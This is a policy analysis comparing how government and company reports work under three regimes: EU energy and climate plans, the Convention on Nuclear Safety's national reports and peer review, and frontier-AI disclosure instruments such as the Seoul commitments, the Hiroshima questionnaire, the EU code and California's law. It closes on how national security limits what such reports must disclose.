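In the first round, the Union's renewables target was still 32 per cent. Bulgaria proposed 25 per cent in its draft plan, the Commission recommended at least 27, and Bulgaria pledged just over 27 in its final plan.

Belgium's draft offered 18.3 per cent. The Commission recommended at least 25 per cent, which was 12 points above Belgium's 2020 target of 13 per cent and matched the increase the Union needed as a whole. Belgium's final plan lowered the figure to 17.5 per cent, which the Commission could criticise but not replace. The ban on reducing a contribution did not prevent the cut, because it applies only to updates of a final plan.

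Other countries made up the difference. The Commission calculated that the 2020 plans would together bring renewables to between 33.1 and 33.7 per cent, above the target. The collective target therefore allowed one government to do less than the formula suggested without the Union missing its goal, which set a poor example for the others.

### How far the plans closed the gap

The EU raised its targets before the mid-term update. The European Commission assessed the drafts in December 2023 and published its *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* in May 2025.

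| Measure | Drafts, 2023 | Final plans, 2025 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net emissions cut from 1990 | 51% | 54% | 55% |
| Renewables share in 2030 | About 39% | About 41% | 42.5% |
| Final energy consumption below forecast | 5.8% | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Agence Europe's *Assessment of national energy and climate plans* points out that the 54 per cent figure assumes governments fully implement their measures. The Council of the EU (2025) credited the improvement to governments' responses to the Commission's recommendations and said it demonstrated "the value of the cooperative process".

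The recommendations probably explain part of the increase. But the drafts were due in June 2023, and the EU did not adopt the directive containing the 42.5 per cent target until October. Some governments presumably wrote their drafts before they were ready to commit to the higher target, and would have raised their figures anyway. The totals do not separate the two effects.

Final updates were due on 30 June 2024, but Belgium, Estonia and Poland had still not submitted theirs when the Commission published its assessment 11 months later, according to Travel Tomorrow (2025). The Commission individually assessed 23 plans, so a fourth country evidently had no individual assessment either.

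Since then, it has become a bigger concern that the EU is falling behind the plans than that the plans fall short of the targets. Antena 3's *La Bruxelles se pregătește schimbarea strategiei pentru energia regenerabilă după 2030*, a Romanian report on a draft Commission document seen by Euronews, gives a clean-energy share of 26.2 per cent for 2025. Under the Regulation, the share should have reached about 29.7 per cent by then (20 per cent plus 43 per cent of the 22.5-point increase). The actual share was about 22 per cent in 2020, so it has risen by less than one point a year. Reaching 41 per cent by 2030 would take almost three points a year. In the draft, the Commission also doubts that the EU will reach even 41 per cent.

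If the Commission concludes that the Union missed its 2025 reference point, each member state below its own national reference point has a year from receiving that assessment to add measures. One option is a voluntary payment into an EU fund for renewable projects. The next assessment is due by 31 October 2027, so measures added at the one-year deadline would have about two years to affect the 2030 result.

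### Full plans and weak plans

A government can complete a chapter that a template requires without making it convincing. In May 2025 the Commission judged Ireland's plan far from sufficient (*Ireland’s energy and climate plan far from sufficient, EU Commission finds*, The Irish Times, 2025). On the same day, Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency published emissions projections that also pointed to a widening gap. A Paris expert review could not have reached the Commission's verdict, because its reviewers may not judge whether a pledge or policy is adequate.

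The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found little indication in a 2023 special report that planned action would be enough to meet the 2030 targets, or that enough money would be available, particularly from private investors. Energymagz's *EU member states narrow gap on 2030 climate targets* reports a later assessment by Climate Action Network's European branch, CAN Europe, and its partners, which found that many of the final updated plans lacked clear financing and enforceable measures. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but the auditors had also raised concerns about funding. The Regulation requires only a "general overview" of the investment needed and a "general assessment" of its sources, so a government can comply without showing who will pay for a particular heat network or railway.

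Governments also differed in how much detail they gave. Twenty-two set a target for renewable heating and cooling in line with the revised renewables directive, and 11 included a specific target for industry's use of fuels made with renewable electricity, such as hydrogen, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2025)274* (2025).

### The template, the reply and the power behind it

The EU plans differ from Paris pledges in at least three ways that could explain their results. The template is more detailed, the Commission replies to each draft, and the Commission has legal powers over member governments.

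The 2020 plans allow a rough test of the reply. Countries reported renewables and efficiency to the Commission in the same template, but the Regulation treated them differently. If renewables contributions were too low, the Commission had to issue recommendations and had a formula to base them on. For efficiency, recommendations were optional and there was no formula. The renewables total exceeded its target, while the efficiency total came to between 29 and 30 per cent against a target of 32.5. An agreed benchmark may therefore have helped. But the cost of wind and solar power was falling, whereas saving energy often means renovating millions of homes, so renewables might have done better under any procedure. EU lawmakers added a formula for efficiency in 2023, but efficiency was still furthest from its target in 2025.

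The Commission's powers are easier to see in how it enforces reporting duties. In March 2026 it opened legal proceedings against Austria and Romania because their progress reports, due a year earlier, were incomplete, according to Mediafax's *Comisia European deschide o nouă procedură de infrigement în cazul României* (2026). Each government had two months to respond. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can issue a formal opinion and then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties, whereas the Paris compliance committee cannot refer a country to a court.

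The Commission used these proceedings to obtain missing information. It cannot sue a government simply for choosing a lower renewables figure than the formula suggests, because the contribution is not a binding national target. Its other means of pressure is new EU law. If the plans fall short collectively, the Regulation requires the Commission to propose measures at Union level, which for efficiency may cover products, buildings and transport. A government that writes a weak plan may therefore face rules it likes less than those it could have chosen. EREF (2026), a renewable energy industry federation, called the plans the Commission's "most effective coordination and enforcement tool" without binding national targets.

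Treaty drafters could copy the assessment, the published recommendations and the duty to give reasons without creating a European Commission. Governments might respond less often than EU members do, however, because EU members also face the court and the prospect of further legislation. Even under that pressure, three governments had still not filed 11 months after the deadline, and Belgium kept its low figure in the first round. A treaty body without such powers would probably see more late filings and more low figures left unchanged.

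### The revision in late 2026

The Commission is now rewriting the Regulation for the period after 2030. It ran a public consultation from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, according to Transition Pathways' *Governance of the Energy Union and Climate Action* (2026). At a workshop in May, officials still planned a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, intended to "simplify, strengthen and modernise" the rules, according to the European Commission's *Second workshop on the revision of the Governance Regulation* (2026).

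Simplifying the template may conflict with strengthening it. CAN Europe (2026) wants the new template to keep the two projections and to require, for each policy, a timeline, the sources of finance and the expected effect in numbers. It also wants the national renewables and efficiency contributions to become binding, which would change a rule about what governments must write into one about how much they must do. The draft Commission document on renewables suggests little support for this, as it relies more on investment in grids and storage than on additional obligations.

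The proposal has since been delayed. Citing Politico, Semenova (2026) reports in *The EU has postponed the update to its environmental legislation until 2027* that the European Commission has put off a package of energy and climate laws until at least the first quarter of 2027. The package includes a reform of the basic regulation on implementing EU climate law, which appears to be this proposal. In November, the Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) still described the framework for the next decade as under development.

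The delay matters because drafts of the next plans are due on 1 January 2028. The current Regulation took about two years to pass, from the Commission's proposal in late 2016 to adoption in December 2018, and the first drafts were due 20 days later. If the revision takes as long, governments will have to draft their plans for 2031 to 2040 under the old template, unless the EU moves the deadline.

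## Article-by-article guidelines for national nuclear safety reports

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to report on how they keep land-based civil nuclear power plants safe. Other governments review the reports, and there is no equivalent of the European Commission to assess them or sue over missing ones. States drew up the treaty after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and it has been in force since October 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs its secretariat.

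The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* imposes broad duties. For example, each Party must set up a regulator and ensure that its plants have enough money and trained staff, but the convention specifies no funding or staffing levels. The preamble commits states to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Article 5 requires each Party to report, before every review meeting, on what it has done to meet each obligation.

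The meetings take place every three years. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the pandemic prevented the one due in 2020, and the Parties merged it with the 2023 meeting.

### The regulator's independence in three texts

The Parties have agreed on guidelines for what a report should cover, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/572. The Parties first issued them in 1998, and the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) is the eighth revision. The guidelines follow the treaty article by article, but they are advisory, whereas the Paris list is compulsory. They give examples of what Parties "might address, where appropriate", and each state may choose the form, length and structure of its report.

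Article 8 shows how the list adds to the treaty. Its second paragraph concerns the regulator's independence, which is also relevant to who writes the national report. The third row of the table comes from the title page of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published in May 2026.

| Text | Wording on the regulator and others |
|---|---|
| Treaty, Article 8(2) | Parties must take steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy |
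| Guidelines | The regulator's place in government, to whom it reports, how the state keeps it separate from such bodies, and how it can make safety decisions independently |
| US report | "Prepared by: U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)" |

If a government had only the treaty text to follow, it could write that its regulator is independent by law. The items in the guidelines make that answer look incomplete. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. A report that described the regulator's place in government would have shown readers this, whatever the law said about independence.

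The US title page shows the regulator sharing the work with INPO, the industry body that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island. This does not breach Article 8. The guidelines invite operators to contribute because they have the main responsibility for safety and know their plants best. France's regulator also coordinated contributions from others, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The guidelines call for each report to separate the regulator's actions from the operators', so that readers know whose claims they are reading, and to separate what the rules require from what has happened in practice.

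Reports should also number their sections by treaty article, so that a reviewer can compare how several countries treat the same duty. The guidelines suggest about 150 pages for a country with nuclear plants. Sixty-one of the 98 Parties have never had a nuclear plant and can file much shorter reports, mainly on their laws, regulator and emergency plans.

### How the guidelines extended a duty

Formally, the guidelines cannot add obligations, because the treaty text prevails wherever an item seems to go further, but they have recorded at least one extension. Article 6 required each state to review once the safety of the plants it already had when it joined. The Parties came to treat this as a continuing duty to assess and improve existing plants. Under the current guidelines, later reports should typically name the plants a Party has decided to shut down and explain why it is keeping the others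 open, including any that do not meet the treaty's requirements.

The guidelines' list on siting covers earthquakes that cause tsunamis, failures at several reactors at once, and loss of access to the site, probably because of Fukushima. Parties can change the guidelines by consensus at a meeting, whereas an amendment to the treaty needs ratification.

### The amendment that became a reporting rule

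Switzerland tried the harder route of amending the Convention in December 2013, when it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18, on design and construction. A two-thirds majority agreed to call a conference on the proposal, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the Parties concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment. They adopted the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) instead.

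| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | A political commitment that guides Parties "as appropriate" |
| New plants | Prevent accidents, and avoid releases that contaminate land off site for a long time | Much the same aims, and also avoid early releases |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular safety assessments, and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
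| Reporting | Automatic, because Parties report on every obligation | Reports should reflect the principles and describe planned improvements |

Existing plants were the main difficulty. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said many countries feared "massive cost increases" from refitting them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. He called the opposition mainly political, because some governments would have struggled to get an amended treaty ratified at home. A senior US official argued that ratification would have distracted Parties from participating fully in the Convention. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Wanner said the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

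Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, replied that a split into two regimes would have been "a clear loss". The amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, perhaps leaving out those with the most old reactors. The Declaration applied to all 77 Parties at once and governed their next reports. But Switzerland lost most of what it wanted for existing plants, since each government decides which improvements are reasonably practicable. As with climate pledges at Katowice, states were more willing to accept a duty to explain than a common standard.

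At the latest review meeting, in April 2026, the Parties said that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. The statement is based on governments' own accounts and does not include the number of old plants they have improved. A government could still be aligned after judging an upgrade impracticable.

### How peer review follows a problem

At the start of a review cycle, any Party may send written questions to any other about its report. The Parties then divide into country groups, each including states with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each state presents its report to its group and answers the written questions and any further ones. The group then agrees a review report on that state by consensus.

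The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) define what the review groups look for. A Challenge is a difficult issue for the country or "a weakness that needs to be remediated". A Suggestion is an area for improvement. A Good Practice is a proven measure that few other countries have adopted but similar ones could use. Peers can say that something is inadequate, which expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement may not say about a pledge or policy. But the reviewed state belongs to the group that must agree on findings, so it can probably resist one, and in many cases it has named the Challenge itself.

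A state that follows the guidelines must answer each Challenge in its next national report. The table traces an invented Challenge through the current cycle, with approximate dates based on a meeting that starts on 9 April 2029.

| Date | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The group records a Challenge | The regulator must replace 30 of its 90 inspectors, who will retire by 2030 |
| Late August 2028 | The next national report responds | It has hired 18 people |
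| December 2028 | Other Parties send questions | How many of the 18 can lead an inspection? |
| March 2029 | The government answers in writing | Six |
| April 2029 | The group records the follow-up | Progress, but the Challenge remains |

The question brings out a fact the report omitted, that only six of the 18 recruits can do the work. Without it, readers would think the recruits were more than half of the solution. Outsiders may never see that exchange. The secretariat publishes the national reports unless a Party objects, but the review reports go only to the Parties, whose discussions are confidential under Article 27. The public can therefore follow a Challenge from one report to the next only to the extent that the government repeats it.

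The published records of successive meetings show a recurring problem with participation in the review. In 2014 the Parties reminded one another of their duty to attend and participate fully. In 2017 they asked the IAEA to hold workshops for countries without nuclear plants, and it held several between 2019 and 2024. The presidents of the 2017 and 2023 meetings still noted that too few Parties met all their review obligations, and the Parties recorded the same problem in 2026. Membership had grown from 77 in 2015 to 98, and many of the newcomers had no nuclear plants, so new members may have joined faster than the workshops could prepare them.

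### The review meeting of April 2026

Eighty-seven of the 98 Parties attended the two-week meeting, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026).

| Stage | What Parties did |
|---|---|
| National reports | 85 filed, 11 of them late; 13 did not file |
| Written questions | 65 Parties asked 5,481; 33 asked none |
| Answers | 5,246 on time, 156 late, 79 never |
| Presentations | 79 Parties presented; 8 attended but did not |
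| Findings | 164 Challenges, 57 Suggestions, 22 Good Practices and 207 areas of good performance |

None of the 13 countries that filed no report has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less for safety than they might seem to. The lapses by China and Bangladesh are more worrying. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear fleets, filed late. Bangladesh, which is building its first plants, was one of three Parties that did not answer the written questions they received.

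The Parties identified five common issues for the next reports: staffing, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in safety-related work, emergency planning for events such as war, and supply chains. They also plan to discuss which reactors the Convention should cover. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* says that France, Japan and Canada proposed this discussion because reactor technology is changing quickly. The current definition covers only plants on land, so it would exclude designs such as a power reactor on a barge.

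War also raised the question of who may report on a plant, which guidelines on a report's contents do little to settle. One Party, evidently Ukraine, said that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation. Russia, which occupies the Zaporizhzhya plant, attempted to report on it. The UK government rejected this in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), arguing that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant and that letting another state do so would undermine the whole review. The published summary gives no ruling and refers readers to a separate report by the meeting's president for the Parties' conflicting statements.

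### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain that the reports are uneven and that some states face few questions. The 2026 figures partly support them. The 65 Parties that sent questions averaged 84 each, but the summary does not list how many each state received. According to the summary, "most" Parties that presented a report were asked something in their group, which implies that some were asked nothing. The country groups are partly meant to prevent this by guaranteeing every state that takes part a session on its own report.

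The groups also judge differently from one another. The Parties introduced checklists to make the groups' findings more consistent, but found that methods and results still varied in 2026. A country may therefore have fewer Challenges than its neighbour because its plants are safer or because its group was more lenient.

The Parties respond to criticism of their secrecy by saying that confidentiality lets regulators speak frankly, and that they publish more than they did. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* reported after the 2017 meeting that all Parties had made their national reports public for the first time. The discussions remain closed. The 2026 summary names the countries that filed late but no country with a particular safety weakness. Governments can announce their own results, and they may well choose the flattering ones. For instance, *Lithuania’s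 success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the country's regulator, VATESI, reported that all the participants agreed that Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations.

### Effect on safety

In a message accompanying a US State Department letter on the treaty (1995), President Clinton urged the US Senate to approve ratification, writing that the Convention, with its compulsory reports and reviews, "should encourage countries to improve nuclear safety domestically". According to the IAEA's 2024 guide, review meetings in the first decade showed that countries had learned technical lessons and were making improvements. This is evidence that countries made improvements, but not that the reviews caused them.

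The Fukushima disaster is the strongest evidence that the reviews have limits. At the fourth review meeting, in 2008, the national reports and group discussions covered every article of the Convention, according to the meeting's summary (IAEA, 2008). Three years later, a tsunami caused the accident at a plant in Japan, a member state. Reviewers had relied on what governments wrote and had not inspected plants. One accident does not prove that the reviews achieve nothing, because nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented.

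By 2015 nearly all Parties with operating plants had completed or promised new safety assessments. National regulators, regional bodies and a separate IAEA action plan were all pressing for them, and nobody seems to have measured how much the Convention contributed.

The Parties could learn more from their own records. Their review reports document what each state has done about earlier Challenges, so in 2029 the secretariat could publish how many of the 164 Challenges from 2026 states had resolved, without naming any country. The effectiveness survey the Parties commissioned in April will focus on recent changes to the review process, not on the safety of the plants.

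## What existing AI instruments ask governments and companies to disclose

The climate, energy and nuclear rules all set out what governments must write about their own conduct. Most disclosure rules for advanced AI apply to companies instead. A frontier developer may have to describe the risks it tests for, the point at which it would hold a model back and who makes that decision. Few comparable requirements apply to a government that regulates or tests the same model.

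### What governments have agreed to report

The main exception is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty of the Council of Europe (2024), which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 24 requires each Party to report to a conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, with "details of the activities undertaken" to apply the convention. The article does not list what the reports must cover, and the conference decides their format and process.

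The conference could therefore write the list of required information after states have joined, as the CMA did for climate pledges. Its mandate is arguably narrower, because the Paris Agreement refers to decisions on the information itself and Article 24 only to format and process. But if the conference can set the format of reports, it can probably also decide what information they must contain.

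The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Private companies build most frontier models, so this declaration may be the most useful item for a foreign reader, though a government can amend it at any time. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted states to accept that its principles applied fully to companies.

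Even a thorough report would leave out much of the work on frontier models. The convention generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so a company's internal work on an unreleased model may fall outside it. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

Other talks between governments do not seem to have produced a reporting format. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives of 170 countries and more than 1,500 written submissions (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). Participants called for a move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation" (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026), but neither account mentions any information that states agreed to provide.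 The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

The United States and China have come closer to agreeing on how to handle AI incidents. In September 2026 their leaders decided to set up a channel for such incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. Without a definition, each government can decide for itself whether to use the channel for a stolen model or an intrusion by an AI agent.

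In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). As reported, these commitments would let the governments warn each other and exchange information in private, but neither has promised to file a description of its own policy.

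### Company promises at Seoul and Hiroshima

The best-known content rules from the AI summits apply to companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, each promised to publish a safety framework for its frontier models before the next summit. The text of the pledge, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments.

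Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. As with the fairness heading for climate pledges, the company chooses its own standard but must give reasons for it.

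Under the last commitment, companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. A citizen could therefore learn from a company's framework that a government institute had tested a model, even though none of the agreements described above obliges the government to publish this itself.

The Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies used a questionnaire instead. They agreed a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find ways to monitor its use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*,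 has 39 questions, most of them open. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of them with lists of options and adds new subjects.

| Subject | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How the company defines "unreasonable risks" | How it sets the threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, or what it uses instead |
| Secure testing | When and how it tests in secure environments | Fifteen measures to choose from, including limits on internet access |
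| Outside testers | Whether and how it uses independent experts | The same, and whether a national AI institute took part |
| AI agents | No separate question | Controls such as limits on their tools, ways to interrupt them and logs of their actions |
| Cost of reporting | No question | An optional estimate of staff time and yearly expense |

The new format should make answers easier to count, as the common tables did for climate reports, but a tick shows little about how thorough the work was. One company might try to make its model misbehave for an afternoon and another for three months, and both could tick "internal red teaming", the usual name for such tests. Some questions therefore also require a written description. A company without formal thresholds may answer the threshold question by describing its policies and decision criteria instead.

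Version 2.0 also covers two promises from the New Delhi summit. Companies may report whether they publish statistics on how people use their models, and whether they test models in under-represented languages. Both promises concern the spread and usefulness of AI more than severe risks.

### What companies wrote under the Hiroshima questionnaire

Nineteen companies had published answers by April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round produced 25 reports in total, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD analysed them in September 2025. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisory firms, and research and educational institutions.

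According to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a press release reposted by the chamber of commerce EACCNY, the study found that many respondents were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI. This is weak evidence that practice improved, because the study covers only one round of answers and any trend must come from the companies' accounts of their own past. Participation was also voluntary, and companies with little to report had less reason to take part.

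Participants told the organisers that answering the questions had helped them internally. That is plausible, since climate officials said much the same about their own reports, but it does not show that outsiders learned anything new. The answers may also be brief. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that a company needs three to four hours to complete the questionnaire, which leaves only a few minutes to write each answer unless staff can copy from existing documents.

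### The European and American lists

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more demanding list in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by the computation used to train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

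This kind of threshold only determines which models the rules cover, while a company's risk thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon.

The code prescribes some of the substance of companies' risk assessments as well as what their documents must contain. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The company then defines its own levels of risk, justifies which ones it will accept and estimates when its models will reach the next level. This estimate, like the emissions projections in climate reports, gives the regulator some warning. Companies send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

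California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, is closer to a minimum-content rule. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, which include:

- the standards and best practices they follow;
- thresholds for catastrophic risk and the measures that reduce it;
- the use of outside assessors;
- protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
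- incidents, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

The law defines a catastrophic risk, for example as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the tests. A company could publish a lenient threshold and still comply, though readers could see it and compare it with a competitor's. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

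The lists differ most over incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody was hurt, a signatory to the EU code would have five days to report the theft as a serious breach. California's definition covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the company might not have to report it there. California allows 15 days to report incidents that qualify, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours.

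### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

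- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord's four layers are rules about what companies do, and the only reports they mention stay with the company's board, so a company could follow all four without publishing anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set a common testing method or name one auditor for all the companies. A common reporting format could still follow, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and the text allows that governments might later turn the steps into law. Trump signed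 alongside the companies, but none of the four layers applies to the government.

### The fields side by side

In the table, "describe" means the instrument calls for describing the practice to a regulator or the public. "Do" means it calls for the practice but has no separate reporting item for it. A dash means neither.

| Field | Council of Europe (governments) | Seoul (companies) | Hiroshima 2.0 (companies) | EU code (companies) | California (companies) | White House accord (companies) |
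|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Do | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | Do |
| Thresholds | – | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | – |
| Evaluation methods | Do | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | Do |
| Response when a threshold is met | – | Describe | Optional | Describe | Describe | – |
| Security of models | – | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | – |
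| Incident reporting | – | Do | Describe | Describe | Describe | – |
| Internal governance | – | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | Do |
| Outside review | – | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe | Do |

The Council of Europe column reflects the treaty as it stands. Parties must take measures to identify and assess risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. They would cover these measures in their general report, but each could decide how much detail to give.

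The four middle columns look almost identical, but what they ask for differs greatly in depth. For example, a company can satisfy the Seoul commitment on outside review by explaining that it involves no outsiders. California requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors. The EU code generally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

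All four lists leave the choice of tests largely to the company, as one would expect without agreed methods. They also contain little about comparing one year's document with the next. Seoul signatories promise to explain changes in their approach publicly, and California requires a company's framework to cover how the company revisits it, but neither the Seoul commitments nor California's rules have anything like the consistency rules in the climate accounting guidance.

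### Detailed lists for developers, almost none for governments

Suppose a company finds before release that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone could read in its published framework what it had said it would do in that case. If the company released the model in the EU with added safeguards, it would send the AI Office a report on its tests and those safeguards. In California, the company would have to publish a summary of its assessment. Under the White House accord, the result might reach a board committee.

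No comparable document would show what the company's government planned to do. The government might have tested the model itself or have the legal power to stop its release, but none of the instruments reviewed here commits it to describe either in a common format. If several countries received the same warning, their governments could not look up one another's plans the way they can look up climate pledges.

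A separate report would partly duplicate laws that are already public, and governments might object to it for that reason. Anyone can read California's statute, and the EU's plan to join the Council of Europe convention comes with draft declarations, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*. But readers cannot tell from a statute whether an agency has staff who can test a model, or what the agency does with the incident reports it receives. Nuclear regulators already answer questions of this kind in their national reports, even though their laws are public too.

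Governments could also start from the company lists. Officials have already negotiated items on thresholds, security and outside review, and some of their regulators read the resulting disclosures. The Parties to the Council of Europe convention could agree to add a similar list to its reporting format without amending the convention. The list would still bind only states that join, and the convention's exclusions for unreleased systems and national security would apply to it.

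## National security as a limit on required disclosure

A full report on frontier AI could contain information that a hostile state or a criminal group would pay for, whereas a report on methane from cattle reveals little of military value. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the model is worth stealing. A description of how testers got round those safeguards would also show others how to do it. Armed forces may use the same model as the public, so a treaty cannot exclude military uses as easily as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does by covering only civil nuclear power plants.

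Security is probably the hardest subject to report on. *Security of Nuclear Information*, a guide for states with nuclear material, warns that sensitive information may help people planning a malicious act and advises states to identify, classify and secure it. Disclosures about AI carry the same risk. If a government reported that a named developer kept no record of which employees had copied its weights, a thief would learn which company to target and that a bribed employee might go unnoticed. But other governments have good reason to ask about these defences, because thieves could use a model stolen in one country to attack another.

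### How treaties word their secrecy clauses

| Treaty | Wording | Effect on a report |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 27 | The treaty "shall not affect" states' rights and duties under their own law "to protect information from disclosure" | Each state decides what to leave out and need not say that it has |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States may protect secrets "provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance" | The state must still answer, but few people may see the answer |
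| Council of Europe's AI convention | A Party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Whole activities drop out of the report |
| Paris transparency guidelines | The code "C" where reporting "would involve the disclosure of confidential information" | The number disappears, but the reader can see the gap |

The nuclear clause in the IAEA text exempts information such as personal data, commercial secrets, and details of national security or the physical protection of plants. Because national law sets the limit, a government can widen the exemption by changing its law. Other Parties can question a passage that lacks detail during peer review, but the government can decline to answer on the same grounds. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which deals with theft, likewise does not oblige a state to provide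 information that would endanger its security or the protection of the material.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare chemical weapons and certain chemical factories, and treats who may see those declarations as a separate question. Members submit them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects the declared weapons and factories. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, either the member or the organisation's Director-General can mark declared information as confidential. The OPCW still routinely passes every member's declarations to the other members, because they need them to judge whether that member is complying. Confidentiality mainly limits publication, and the public normally gets only general information unless the member agrees to release more.

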